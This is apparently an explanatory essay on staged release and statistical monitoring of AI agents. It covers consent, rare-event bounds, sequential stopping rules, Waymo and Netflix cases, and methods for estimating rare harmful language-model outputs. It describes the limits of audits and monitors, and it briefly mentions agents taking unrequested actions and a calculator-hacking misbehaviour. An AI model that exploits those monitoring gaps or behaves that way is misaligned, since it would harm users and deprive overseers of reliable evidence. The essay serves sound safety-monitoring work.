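Random assignment includes people who never asked to be in a test. In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to find out whether other people's moods affected what those users wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote only about one fewer positive word per thousand. When the researchers published the study in 2014, they wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy at sign-up. Critics objected that Facebook had tried to alter people's emotions without asking them. The journal then published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

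Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics, defended such experiments. Facebook's ordinary algorithm also chose which posts people saw, and nobody knew how that affected their moods. Meyer used the term "A/B illusion" for the habit of objecting to a comparison between two versions while accepting that a company may impose either one, untested, on everybody.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel regards the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, whether or not anyone measures the results, because some of its effects will appear only in use. In 2016 he proposed 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. Several describe a good staged release, in which the people in charge contain and monitor the risks, increase the scale deliberately and are willing to stop. Others require that the people affected know about the experiment, have some influence over it and can withdraw. He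 also asks for extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, compensation for irreversible harm, and approval by a democratically legitimate body.

Suppose the new browser agent would double the harm rate from 5 to 10 per 10,000 sessions. Over 10 million sessions, a full launch would cause 5,000 extra harm events, and without a control group the company might never discover why. A test on 1% of those sessions would cause 50 extra events and could help the company prevent the rest. This is a convincing reason to measure releases, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret, since the company can measure a release and also ask its users for consent.

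The company should ask every eligible user for consent, then randomly assign those who agree. If only those about to receive the new agent could refuse, the two groups would no longer be comparable. The notice should explain in plain words that the user may get either version, what the new agent might do wrong, and which sessions people will read. The guidelines call for active consent with no box ticked beforehand, so the company should not turn on the new agent until the user has chosen between taking part and keeping the old version. If 30% refuse, the company should report that the result applies only to the other 70%.

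Users should be able to return to the old version at any time without losing features or support. If the agent buys something they did not request, the company should refund them promptly without making them prove the agent was at fault. People outside the trial, such as someone who receives a misdirected message, have had no chance to refuse, so the agent's messages should include a way to contact the company and claim compensation. These measures would answer most of the objection to Facebook's study, but they would not meet van de Poel's condition of democratic approval, because a company cannot grant itself that approval.

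## Working out how much use each stage needs

A stage needs enough use to provide good evidence, but any use beyond that exposes people to risk unnecessarily. Before a stage starts, the browser-agent company can calculate how many sessions it needs from the limit it has set, the harm rate it expects and the chance of a wrong conclusion it will accept. Hypothesis B, that irreversible losses occur at a rate of no more than 1 per 100,000 sessions, is harder to test because the harm is so rare that even a long test may not include a case.

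### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the new agent completes *n* sessions without an irreversible loss. If the true rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

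*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The same derivation works at other confidence levels (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*), and for 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Sessions without a loss | 95% upper bound |
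|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 per 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 |

Hypothesis B therefore needs at least 300,000 clean sessions. If staff complete 5,000 sessions without a loss, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per 10,000, which is 60 times the limit. It may well be far lower, but the company can't yet show that.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many people they followed, and for how long. If the company's checks would catch only half of all irreversible losses, 300,000 sessions with no detected loss support an upper bound of only 2 per 100,000, and the company needs 600,000 to support a bound of 1 per 100,000. A session doesn't count until its waiting period for refunds has passed.

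### The cost of allowing no events

One loss in 300,000 sessions raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per 100,000, so the agent fails. An acceptable agent will often fail this way. If the true rate is half the limit, the company should expect 1.5 losses in 300,000 sessions, and the chance of seeing none is *e*<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 22%. Even an agent whose true rate is a tenth of the limit has only a 74% chance of passing.

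The company can make the test fairer by allowing a few losses over a longer run. Each plan in this table gives an agent exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing.

| Losses allowed | Sessions needed | Passes at half the limit | Passes at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 475,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 776,000 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 1,945,000 | 82% | Over 99% |

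Allowing one loss is a sensible compromise if the company expects its agent to be far safer than the limit. If it expects a loss rate near half the limit, it needs almost two million sessions or a better agent.

The company has to choose its plan before the stage begins. Suppose it plans for 300,000 sessions with no losses, sees one loss, and then extends the stage to 475,000 sessions because a plan of that length allows one. An agent at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. A sequential test allows for repeated looks at the data and may need fewer sessions, but the company must plan those looks in advance too.

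A single loss in the staff stage is much stronger evidence that the agent exceeds the limit. An agent exactly at the limit would have only about a 5% chance of causing a loss in 5,000 sessions, so one loss at this stage is a good reason to stop.

### Comparing the two agents

For Hypothesis A, the company compares the new agent's rate of unrequested actions with the old agent's 5 per 10,000, and it needs to rule out a rate of 10. The usual formula for the number of sessions in each group is

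*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*<sub>old</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>old</sub>) + *p*<sub>new</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>new</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>)²

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided error of 5% and the 1.282 to a power of 90%. With rates of 0.0005 and 0.001, the formula gives about 51,000 sessions per group. With that many sessions, an agent with twice the old agent's harm rate passes about 5% of the time. An agent as safe as the old one passes about 97% of the time, more than the planned 90%, because the formula uses the larger random variation of the worse agent.

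An agent with a true rate in between, such as 7 per 10,000, passes only about 62% of the time, even though it is within the safety margin. A stricter margin requires a lot of data. The company needs about 171,000 sessions per group to distinguish a rate of 5 per 10,000 from one of 7.5.

Equal groups need the fewest sessions in total, but the company may care more about limiting how many people use the unproven agent. If the control group has ten times as many sessions, the company needs about 36,000 sessions on the new agent and 360,000 on the old one. This exposes fewer people to risk but gives the reviewers much more to check.

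### When the same people come back

These calculations treat every session as a separate piece of evidence, but one user's sessions tend to be alike. Somebody who books every week through the same confusing airline website may meet the same fault each time. If each user contributes *m* sessions, a common approximation is

effective sessions = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar a user's sessions are. It is 0 if a user who has a harm event in one session is no more likely than other users to have one in another session, and 1 if each user has harm events in either all of their sessions or none.

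Suppose each user contributes 10 sessions and ρ is 0.05. The divisor is 1.45, so 51,000 sessions provide as much evidence as about 35,000 independent ones, and the company needs about 74,000 per group instead. The company assigns business customers by organisation, which reduces the evidence further. With 500 sessions per organisation, even a ρ of 0.01 gives a divisor of about 6.

In the extreme case, whether a loss occurs depends entirely on the user. Then 300,000 clean sessions from 3,000 people provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent sessions, and the bound is 1 per 1,000 instead of 1 per 100,000. The company can estimate ρ for common harms from its old records. For irreversible losses it will have too few cases to do so, so it should recruit many users with a few sessions each instead of a few heavy users.

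### What self-driving cars have shown

The makers of self-driving cars have to measure an even rarer harm. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the same reasoning as the rule of three to calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

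That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show with 80% power that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. The same comparison for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe before the public used them.

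In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes an email from Lorenzo Strigini, who observed that their argument assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, and that it applies when mileage is the only evidence. He still thought the conclusion was right under those conditions.

Ten years later, driverless cars have covered enough miles to answer part of the question. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

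| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row rests on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 9, which is still far below 58. A few events are enough to show a difference this large. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

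It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The company doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful test. Their mileage is close to 275 million, but that threshold applies only if there are no fatal crashes. It is also based on a national death rate that includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

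The mileage also combines many versions of the software. Waymo accepts this because dividing the data would weaken the statistics, and the combined record still shows how the service has affected road safety so far, though it is weaker evidence about the latest version. The record also wasn't the basis for the original launch, since Waymo built it up by carrying passengers, under permits that let companies expand in steps. Waymo uses other evidence to decide whether each new version is ready, and later checks those decisions against the crash record.

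The browser-agent company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It can test Hypothesis A on a small share of users, but it may need its whole customer base to test Hypothesis B. It should therefore stay at the first share of stage 4 until 300,000 sessions, or however many its plan requires, are old enough to judge.

### How common a new problem must be to show up

So far the company has known which harm it was counting. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 also had to work out how common an unknown kind of misbehaviour would have to be before an audit could be expected to find it. Williams and colleagues calculated this threshold as follows:

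1. They sampled about 700,000 of the model's answers.
2. They assumed that the audit would find any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the sample.
3. They allowed for up to 10 new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each type.
4. They found the rate at which a type would appear fewer than 10 times only 0.5% of the time.

A type of misbehaviour that appears 20 times on average meets the last condition. Twenty in 700,000 is about 2.9 per 100,000 answers, or roughly 29,000 per billion. A service that produces billions of answers could therefore produce tens of thousands of cases of a new misbehaviour and still have "no new misbehaviour above the threshold". A type at half the threshold, about 14,000 per billion, would appear fewer than 10 times in the sample about 46% of the time.

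The result depends mostly on the second step, where the researchers assumed perfect detection from the tenth case onwards. Their calculator-hacking test could not confirm this. If the audit reliably noticed a new type of fault only after 50 cases, the threshold would rise to about 10 per 100,000, or 100,000 per billion. A developer could check the assumption by planting 10 examples of an unfamiliar fault in the sample and seeing whether the auditors find them. The calculation also treats the sampled answers as independent.

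### Getting more from fewer sessions

A company can reduce the sessions it needs by bringing in other information, but each way of doing so adds an assumption.

One option is to count near misses and milder events that come before the serious harm. Suppose the old browser agent's records show that one in 100 unrequested actions led to an irreversible loss. If the new agent takes 5 unrequested actions per 10,000 sessions, the company can infer about 0.5 irreversible losses per 100,000 sessions. Tens of thousands of sessions are enough to measure the rate of unrequested actions. This estimate assumes that the new agent's mistakes turn serious as often as the old one's did.

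That assumption failed in Waymo's data. About one in 18 injury crashes involving human drivers was serious or fatal, but only about one in 60 of Waymo's was. Someone who applied the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious ones instead of 3. That prediction would have overstated the danger, but the same method would understate it if a new browser agent made fewer mistakes and lost more money with each. The company should use milder events as a warning and not as proof that Hypothesis B holds.

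The company can also count earlier evidence. Suppose the old agent completed 600,000 sessions without an irreversible loss, and the company decides that four of those sessions count as one with the new agent. It then starts with 150,000 clean sessions and needs only 150,000 more. But the result depends heavily on this exchange rate, which is a judgment about how similar the two agents are. The company should fix the rate before the release. It should also give no credit for tasks the old agent never performed, because that would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake with the untested field.

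Simulations can supply earlier evidence too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results provide useful evidence about deaths that the mileage can't yet provide, but they cover only crashes that human drivers have had, so they would not reveal a new kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

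The company can also test risky situations more often than they occur in real use and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose payments make up 2% of sessions and all irreversible losses happen during payments. After 6,000 payment sessions without a loss, the upper bound on the loss rate in payment sessions is 5 per 10,000. Multiplying by 2% gives an upper bound of 1 per 100,000 for all sessions, the same as 300,000 ordinary sessions without a loss would give.

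This saving depends on knowing which sessions carry the risk. If deleted files also cause losses, the 6,000 payment sessions provide no evidence about those losses. The correction also depends on using the right figure for payments' share of all sessions. If the new agent's popularity raises that share to 5%, the bound rises to 2.5 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for future simulations, but warn that old conversations may not trigger failures that come from a model's new abilities.

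### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same request can produce a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur many times. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the failures to happen.

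Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some requests are much more dangerous than others. For each request in a test set, they estimate its "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They then take the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate to the worst request in a much larger set. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, they assume that for large *n*

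−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) = *a* + *b* ln *n*

where they fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest values. In an invented example, the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. On this line, the worst in 10,000 would succeed about once in 180 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 50. A test set in which the model refused everything could thus predict trouble at a larger scale.

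The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to decide where to look for failures, but not to show that a failure rate is below a strict limit. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways.

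Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real ones come from the same population. Attackers who adapt to the model and customers who find new uses for it break this assumption. The fit also depends on only ten requests, so a different test set could give a noticeably different forecast.

Other methods make rare failures more common in a test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create a less safe version, collects harmful answers from it, and weights each answer by how much less likely the real model is to produce it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer once in 10 attempts, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate for the real model is then one in a million, and a thousand attempts yield about 100 harmful answers to base it on. If the unsafe version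 never produces some important kind of harmful answer that the real model can give, the estimate will usually be too low.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using the second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many answers with the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards the partial answers that seem, from the model's internal signals, most likely to end in the failure. The method loses much of its advantage if those signals are misleading.

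Both approaches have to find actual failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) wanted a method that would work even when nobody can find one. They fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and calculate how often it would cross into the region that produces the unwanted output. One version treats uncorrelated parts of this activity as independent, though they may not be. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, this assumption can bias the estimate.

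Researchers are still working out how far to trust these estimates, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Wu and Hilton's method predicts a single word or word fragment, whereas a browser agent may take dozens of steps on websites that respond to what it does. The browser-agent company can use these methods before release to find the requests most likely to go wrong and add them to its tests. But it should not use such an estimate to reduce the number of sessions Hypothesis B requires until someone has checked the method against real losses caused by agents.

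## Setting the rules for stopping, pausing and going on

The sample sizes calculated so far are only for a single test of the results at the end of a stage. In practice the browser-agent company has to look earlier, because it couldn't justify weeks of further use if the agent made ten unrequested purchases on the first day. But if it runs an ordinary test every day and acts on the first statistically significant result, that result will often be due to chance.

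### Why repeated looks mislead

If two versions are equally safe and the company tests once for a difference at the usual 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%, and with ten tests it is about 19%. Ten unrelated tests would give 40%, but the chance is lower here because each test reuses the data from the one before.

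The statistician Klim McPherson explained this to doctors in a two-page article in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that his remedy for ten looks was to test at 1.07% each time instead of 5%. More looks increase the risk of a false alarm. In a simulated school study in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 looks produced false alarms 37.6% of the time. In theory, a tester with unlimited data is certain to get a false alarm eventually, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

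Boards that monitor drug trials sometimes accept extra false alarms in order to find harm sooner. *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (2020) simulated a board that tests for harm at the same one-sided level at every look. Repeated testing at a 5% level raised the chance of wrongly finding harm at some point to about 20%. At 2.5%, the chance rose to about 10%, but the board was also less likely to detect real harm.

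Repeated looks at the data are more dangerous when the company is deciding whether to go on than when it is deciding whether to stop, because the error is a missed harm rather than a false alarm. Hypothesis A passes if the upper bound on the new agent's harm rate is below 10 per 10,000 sessions. If the company calculates an ordinary bound every day and opens the next stage the first time the bound falls below that limit, an agent whose true harm rate is exactly at the limit gets a new chance to pass each day.

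### Planning the looks in advance

In a group sequential design, investigators fix the number of looks at the data beforehand and use stricter thresholds, so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks stays at 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a biostatistics course text, gives the thresholds for five looks under three common rules. The Haybittle-Peto rule keeps the false alarm rate only approximately at 5%.

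| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.85% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.28% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.17% | 5% |

The Pocock rule makes it easier to stop early but raises the maximum sample the trial might need. In the course text's example, five looks raise it from 168 patients to 200. The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires overwhelming evidence at first and almost the usual standard at the end, so it increases that maximum only slightly. Spotify's *Sequential testing* puts the increase at 1 to 5%. The company plans one look for every day of an experiment.

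These rules assume evenly spaced looks, which are hard to arrange. Alpha spending allows their timing to vary. Investigators decide beforehand how much of the 5% they may use by the time they have a given share of the data, which sets the threshold at each look. If a look planned at 50% of the data takes place at 53%, they adjust the threshold. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian stroke trial that used this method. After a quarter of the patients, the threshold was *p* < 0.0125 and the result was *p* = 0.004, and the investigators stopped the trial because the treatment was clearly working.

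The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at early checks, which makes sense for declaring success but not for stopping harm. Suppose the company checks the data after every 10,000 browser sessions, and an acceptable agent would cause about 5 harm events by the first check. The thresholds in the table are two-sided, so half of each applies to harm. At the first check, the Pocock rule would stop the agent if it had caused at least 12 events, whereas the O'Brien-Fleming rule would require at least 19. The company can use a Pocock rule for stopping and an O'Brien-Fleming rule for passing.

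### Wald's test for the browser agent

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers used for quality control in the Second World War, allows a decision after every session. It compares two possible rates. For Hypothesis A these are the old agent's 5 per 10,000, which the company treats as known, and the unacceptable 10 per 10,000. After *k* harm events in *n* sessions, the data are more likely under the higher rate than under the lower one by a factor of about

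2<sup>*k*</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.0005*n*</sup>

Each harm event doubles this ratio, and each session without one shrinks it slightly. To keep false alarms to about 5% and missed harms to about 10%, the company stops when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18 and clears the agent when it falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln 2 turns these limits into counts:

- Stop for harm if *k* ≥ 4.17 + 0.000721*n*
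- Clear the hypothesis if *k* ≤ 0.000721*n* − 3.25
- Otherwise continue

| Sessions | Stop at | Clear at or below |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 events | Not yet possible |
| 5,000 | 8 events | 0 events |
| 10,000 | 12 events | 3 events |
| 20,000 | 19 events | 11 events |

The test takes about 13,000 sessions on average if the true rate is 5 per 10,000, and slightly fewer if it is 10. A single test at the end with the same error rates would need about 25,000. The test takes longest when the true rate lies between those two. Even then, the average for the browser agent is about 19,000 sessions, but a single run could last much longer. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that Wald's method never became common in drug trials because a trial using it might never reach a decision. The company therefore sets a maximum of 50,000 sessions and treats an undecided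 result as not passed.

The error rates above follow the research convention of treating a false alarm as the worse mistake. In a safety test, a false alarm is often less serious than a missed harm. The company can reverse the rates and accept 10% false alarms and 5% missed harms. At 10,000 sessions, it would then stop at 11 events instead of 12. An agent with no events would need about 5,800 sessions for clearance instead of 4,500. On average, the company would stop an unacceptable agent after about 10,300 sessions instead of 12,300, and clear an acceptable one after about 15,500 instead of 13,000. The plan for 51,000 sessions per group already allows a higher rate of false alarms than of missed harms.

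The weakness of Wald's test is that it assumes a known baseline. If December shopping raises the old agent's rate to 9 per 10,000, as in the earlier example, the test would stop an equally safe new agent about 80% of the time.

A randomised comparison avoids this error but takes more sessions, because chance affects the old agent's count as well. The company can use two groups of equal size and record which group each harm event came from. Half the events should come from the new agent if the two are equally safe, and two thirds if the new one is twice as harmful. The season changes how fast events arrive but not the share from each group, provided it changes both agents' harm rates by the same proportion. Lindon and Malek use this idea to build a more general test, which doesn't require the company to name the higher rate in advance. With Wald's original error rates, the comparison needs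 about 34 harm events on average when the agents are equally safe. At 5 events per 10,000 sessions, that takes about 34,000 sessions in each group.

The company should use both Wald's test on the new agent alone and the randomised comparison of the new agent with the old one. Wald's test gives a quick warning. If it signals a stop, the company pauses and checks whether the old agent has got worse too. The company may move to stage 4 only on the result of the randomised comparison.

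### Bounds that hold at any time

A confidence sequence is a series of ranges, one after each new observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The 95% figure for an ordinary range holds only if the company looks at the data once. With a confidence sequence, the company can look whenever it likes, stop for any reason and still trust the range.

Such methods treat a test as a series of bets that a hypothesis is false. Suppose a gambler starts with $1. If the hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence against the hypothesis at the 5% level, regardless of when it happens. The confidence sequence consists of all the values that such bets have not yet rejected.

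This freedom makes a real effect harder to detect. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a drug trial with 20 evenly spaced looks at the data. A group sequential design detected a real benefit 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a betting method. Repeating an ordinary test gave false alarms in 13 to 15% of trials. The group sequential design loses its advantage if investigators look continuously. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend group sequential designs when the schedule is fixed, and betting methods when looks are frequent or unplanned. Following that advice, the company would use a group sequential design at planned looks to decide whether the agent passes, and a confidence sequence to watch for harm between those looks.

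Any method that can stop early distorts the final estimate. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. Similarly, an agent that passes a safety test early will tend to look safer than it is. If Wald's test clears the browser agent at 3 events in 10,000 sessions, its true rate could easily be 5 in 10,000, so the company shouldn't use the observed rate as the baseline for the next version. The company also shouldn't end the stage when the agent is cleared early, because some harms grow as users come to trust the agent.

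### How Netflix finds faults in seconds

Netflix applies these ideas to canary releases. Its engineers had been trying to catch faults early by rerunning tests during releases that were designed to be run only once, which produces false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) demonstrates the effect on 100 simulated comparisons of identical versions. Two standard tests, repeated after every pair of observations, gave 64 and 57 false alarms, while the paper's sequential method gave none.

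Netflix also wanted to detect harm that doesn't show up in averages. One of its main measures is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. Two versions can have the same average delay even though one has more very long waits, which matter most to people with slow connections, who already have the worst service. Averages can miss harm from a browser agent in the same way. If the old agent makes five $20 mistakes and the new one makes a single $100 mistake, the average loss is the same, but one user is much worse off.

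The Netflix test therefore compares the whole range of delays. For every length of time, it estimates the share of videos that start within that time on each version, and draws a band around each curve. The bands hold at all times, like a confidence sequence. After *n* observations, each band extends above and below its curve by

0.85 × √([ln ln(*en*) + 0.8 ln(1612/*α*)] / *n*)

where *α* is the error allowed for that curve. The test raises an alarm as soon as the new version's band lies entirely on the worse side of the old one's at any point. It ends without an alarm once the bands rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the engineers have chosen.

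In the first of two real cases, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the second, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. Delay measurements could not show this, because a video that never starts has no delay to record. The engineers instead compared the time between successful starts on each version, and the test raised an alarm after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken 30 minutes or more to detect each problem.

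These are two successes that Netflix chose to publish, and they depend on its very high traffic and on faults that software can record instantly. With *α* at 0.005 for each curve, the formula gives a margin of about 9 percentage points after 1,000 observations and about 1 point after 100,000. The browser-agent company would need about 150 million sessions in each group to distinguish a harm rate of 10 per 10,000 from 5 per 10,000 this way. It should use the Netflix test for quantities that every session produces, such as the amount spent or the number of steps, and Wald's test for counts of harm events.

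### Four ways to stop

A stopping rule also has to specify what happens next. In drug trials, investigators may pause enrolment while they find out whether the drug caused an injury, or they may end the trial. A software company can also return users to the old version or remove some of the new version's capabilities.

| Action | Effect | Reason to choose it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | No new sessions start on the new agent | Somebody needs time to investigate | A written review |
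| Narrower permissions | The agent can still search but not, for example, pay | One kind of action causes the harm | Restoring the permission returns the release to stage 1 |
| Rollback | All users return to the old agent | The harm is widespread or has no clear cause | A repaired version starts at stage 1 |
| Permanent stop | The company abandons the version | It cannot repair the fault at an acceptable cost | None |

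The pause should be automatic because it does little harm and because nobody may be available overnight to decide. The other three actions need human judgment, except that rollback should also be automatic for obvious, fast-moving faults. The company should rehearse each action before stage 1, including on sessions in progress, because an agent that stops halfway through a booking may have paid for the flight but not the hotel.

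After stopping a deployment, the company still has duties to people who have used the system. In a trial of atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, investigators stopped treatment after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people, because some had signs of serious liver problems. They then followed the participants for another six months, as Ciolino and colleagues report. The browser-agent company should likewise check past sessions for harm that users have not noticed.

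### Rules for four kinds of warning

The company's rules for four situations follow, with thresholds that are invented like the rest of the example.

A single suspected irreversible loss triggers an automatic pause, and a reviewer examines the session within 24 hours. If the reviewer confirms the loss in stage 1 or 2, the agent fails the stage. In stage 3, the agent stays paused until the company finds and fixes the cause. In stage 4, the loss counts towards the number allowed in the plan for Hypothesis B, and the company may resume only if the plan allows at least one more and the cause is unlikely to affect many more users at once.

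Mild events that cluster, such as several unrequested purchases on one day, may share a cause like a redesigned website, even when the total is still well below Wald's line. A threshold for clusters has to account for how many blocks of sessions are checked. If the true rate is 5 per 10,000, a block of 1,000 sessions has only a 1.4% chance of containing three or more events, but the chance that at least one of 50 such blocks will is about 50%. The chance that at least one of the 50 will contain four or more is about 8%. So three events in a block lead to a review, and four lead to a pause.

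If two testers independently report that something seems wrong, the company stops adding users, even if every metric looks good. Someone outside the product team investigates and answers the testers in writing before the release continues. Under this rule, the testers' unease about GPT-4o would have delayed the launch.

**Loss of monitoring data.** An absence of reports is not evidence of safety, as the Netflix bug showed. If one session in 1,000 leaves no log, the missing sessions alone could contain 10 harm events per 10,000 sessions, which is the company's entire ceiling. The company therefore pauses when more than one session in 5,000 is missing, and never counts an unlogged session as free of harm. Lindon and Malek adapt the check on group sizes so that engineers can run it continuously. The company could then discover that one group is losing data while the stage is still running.

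### Many measures and late reports

Every extra measure adds to the chance of a false alarm, which is why the company reserves its vetoes for serious harms. With 20 independent measures tested at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The harms that can trigger a rollback should therefore have a small combined chance of a false alarm, while dozens of other measures can have looser thresholds that only prompt somebody to look. For large numbers of measures, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

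Some of those measures should cover particular groups of users. Suppose 2% of the agent's users rely on screen readers and have a harm rate of 50 per 10,000, while everyone else has a rate of 4 per 10,000. The overall rate is 4.9 per 10,000, which looks acceptable.

Late reports can make the agent look safer than it is in any of these tests. If the company has confirmed 3 harm events after 10,000 sessions, Wald's test clears the agent. But if half the events have not yet been reported, the true count is 6 and the test should continue. The company should therefore clear the agent using only sessions old enough for their harms to have appeared. When deciding whether to stop the agent, it should also compare all known events with all sessions so far. This second count can't cause extra false alarms, because late reports can only add events.

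Indirect signals can fill part of the gap. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studied fraud detection, where a company may learn only weeks later which payments were fraudulent. The study introduced artificial changes into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Indirect signals detected every change in the kinds of transaction, but missed changes where the transactions looked the same and only their link to fraud differed. A browser agent could have the same problem if an airline started adding insurance to every booking by default. Users' requests would look the same, but the agent would buy something they didn't want.

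Even a perfect rule may take effect too late. While the company waits for reports, the number of further harm events is

harm rate × sessions per day × days of delay

Suppose a faulty agent causes 100 harm events per 10,000 sessions. Wald's test needs only about 500 sessions to stop it. But if reviewers take a week to confirm events and the agent handles 5,000 sessions a day, it will cause about 350 harm events in that week, compared with 14 at 200 sessions a day. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the US drug regulator, makes the related point that designs that adapt to interim data may not suit trials that enrol people much faster than results arrive. The company should therefore set the daily number of sessions by how quickly it can review them. For irreversible losses, it should rely on prevention, for example by holding each large payment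 for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it.

### When people may overrule the rules

Applying a rule rigidly can lead to the wrong decision. For example, all 12 harm events may have come from one website that has since closed, or the count may be acceptable but one event suggests a far more serious problem. Medical guidance allows for judgment in such cases. Ciolino and colleagues advise monitoring boards to treat stopping rules as guidelines and consider them alongside everything else they know. The FDA recommends stating the rule in advance but using statistical methods that remain valid if investigators depart from it after weighing benefits and risks.

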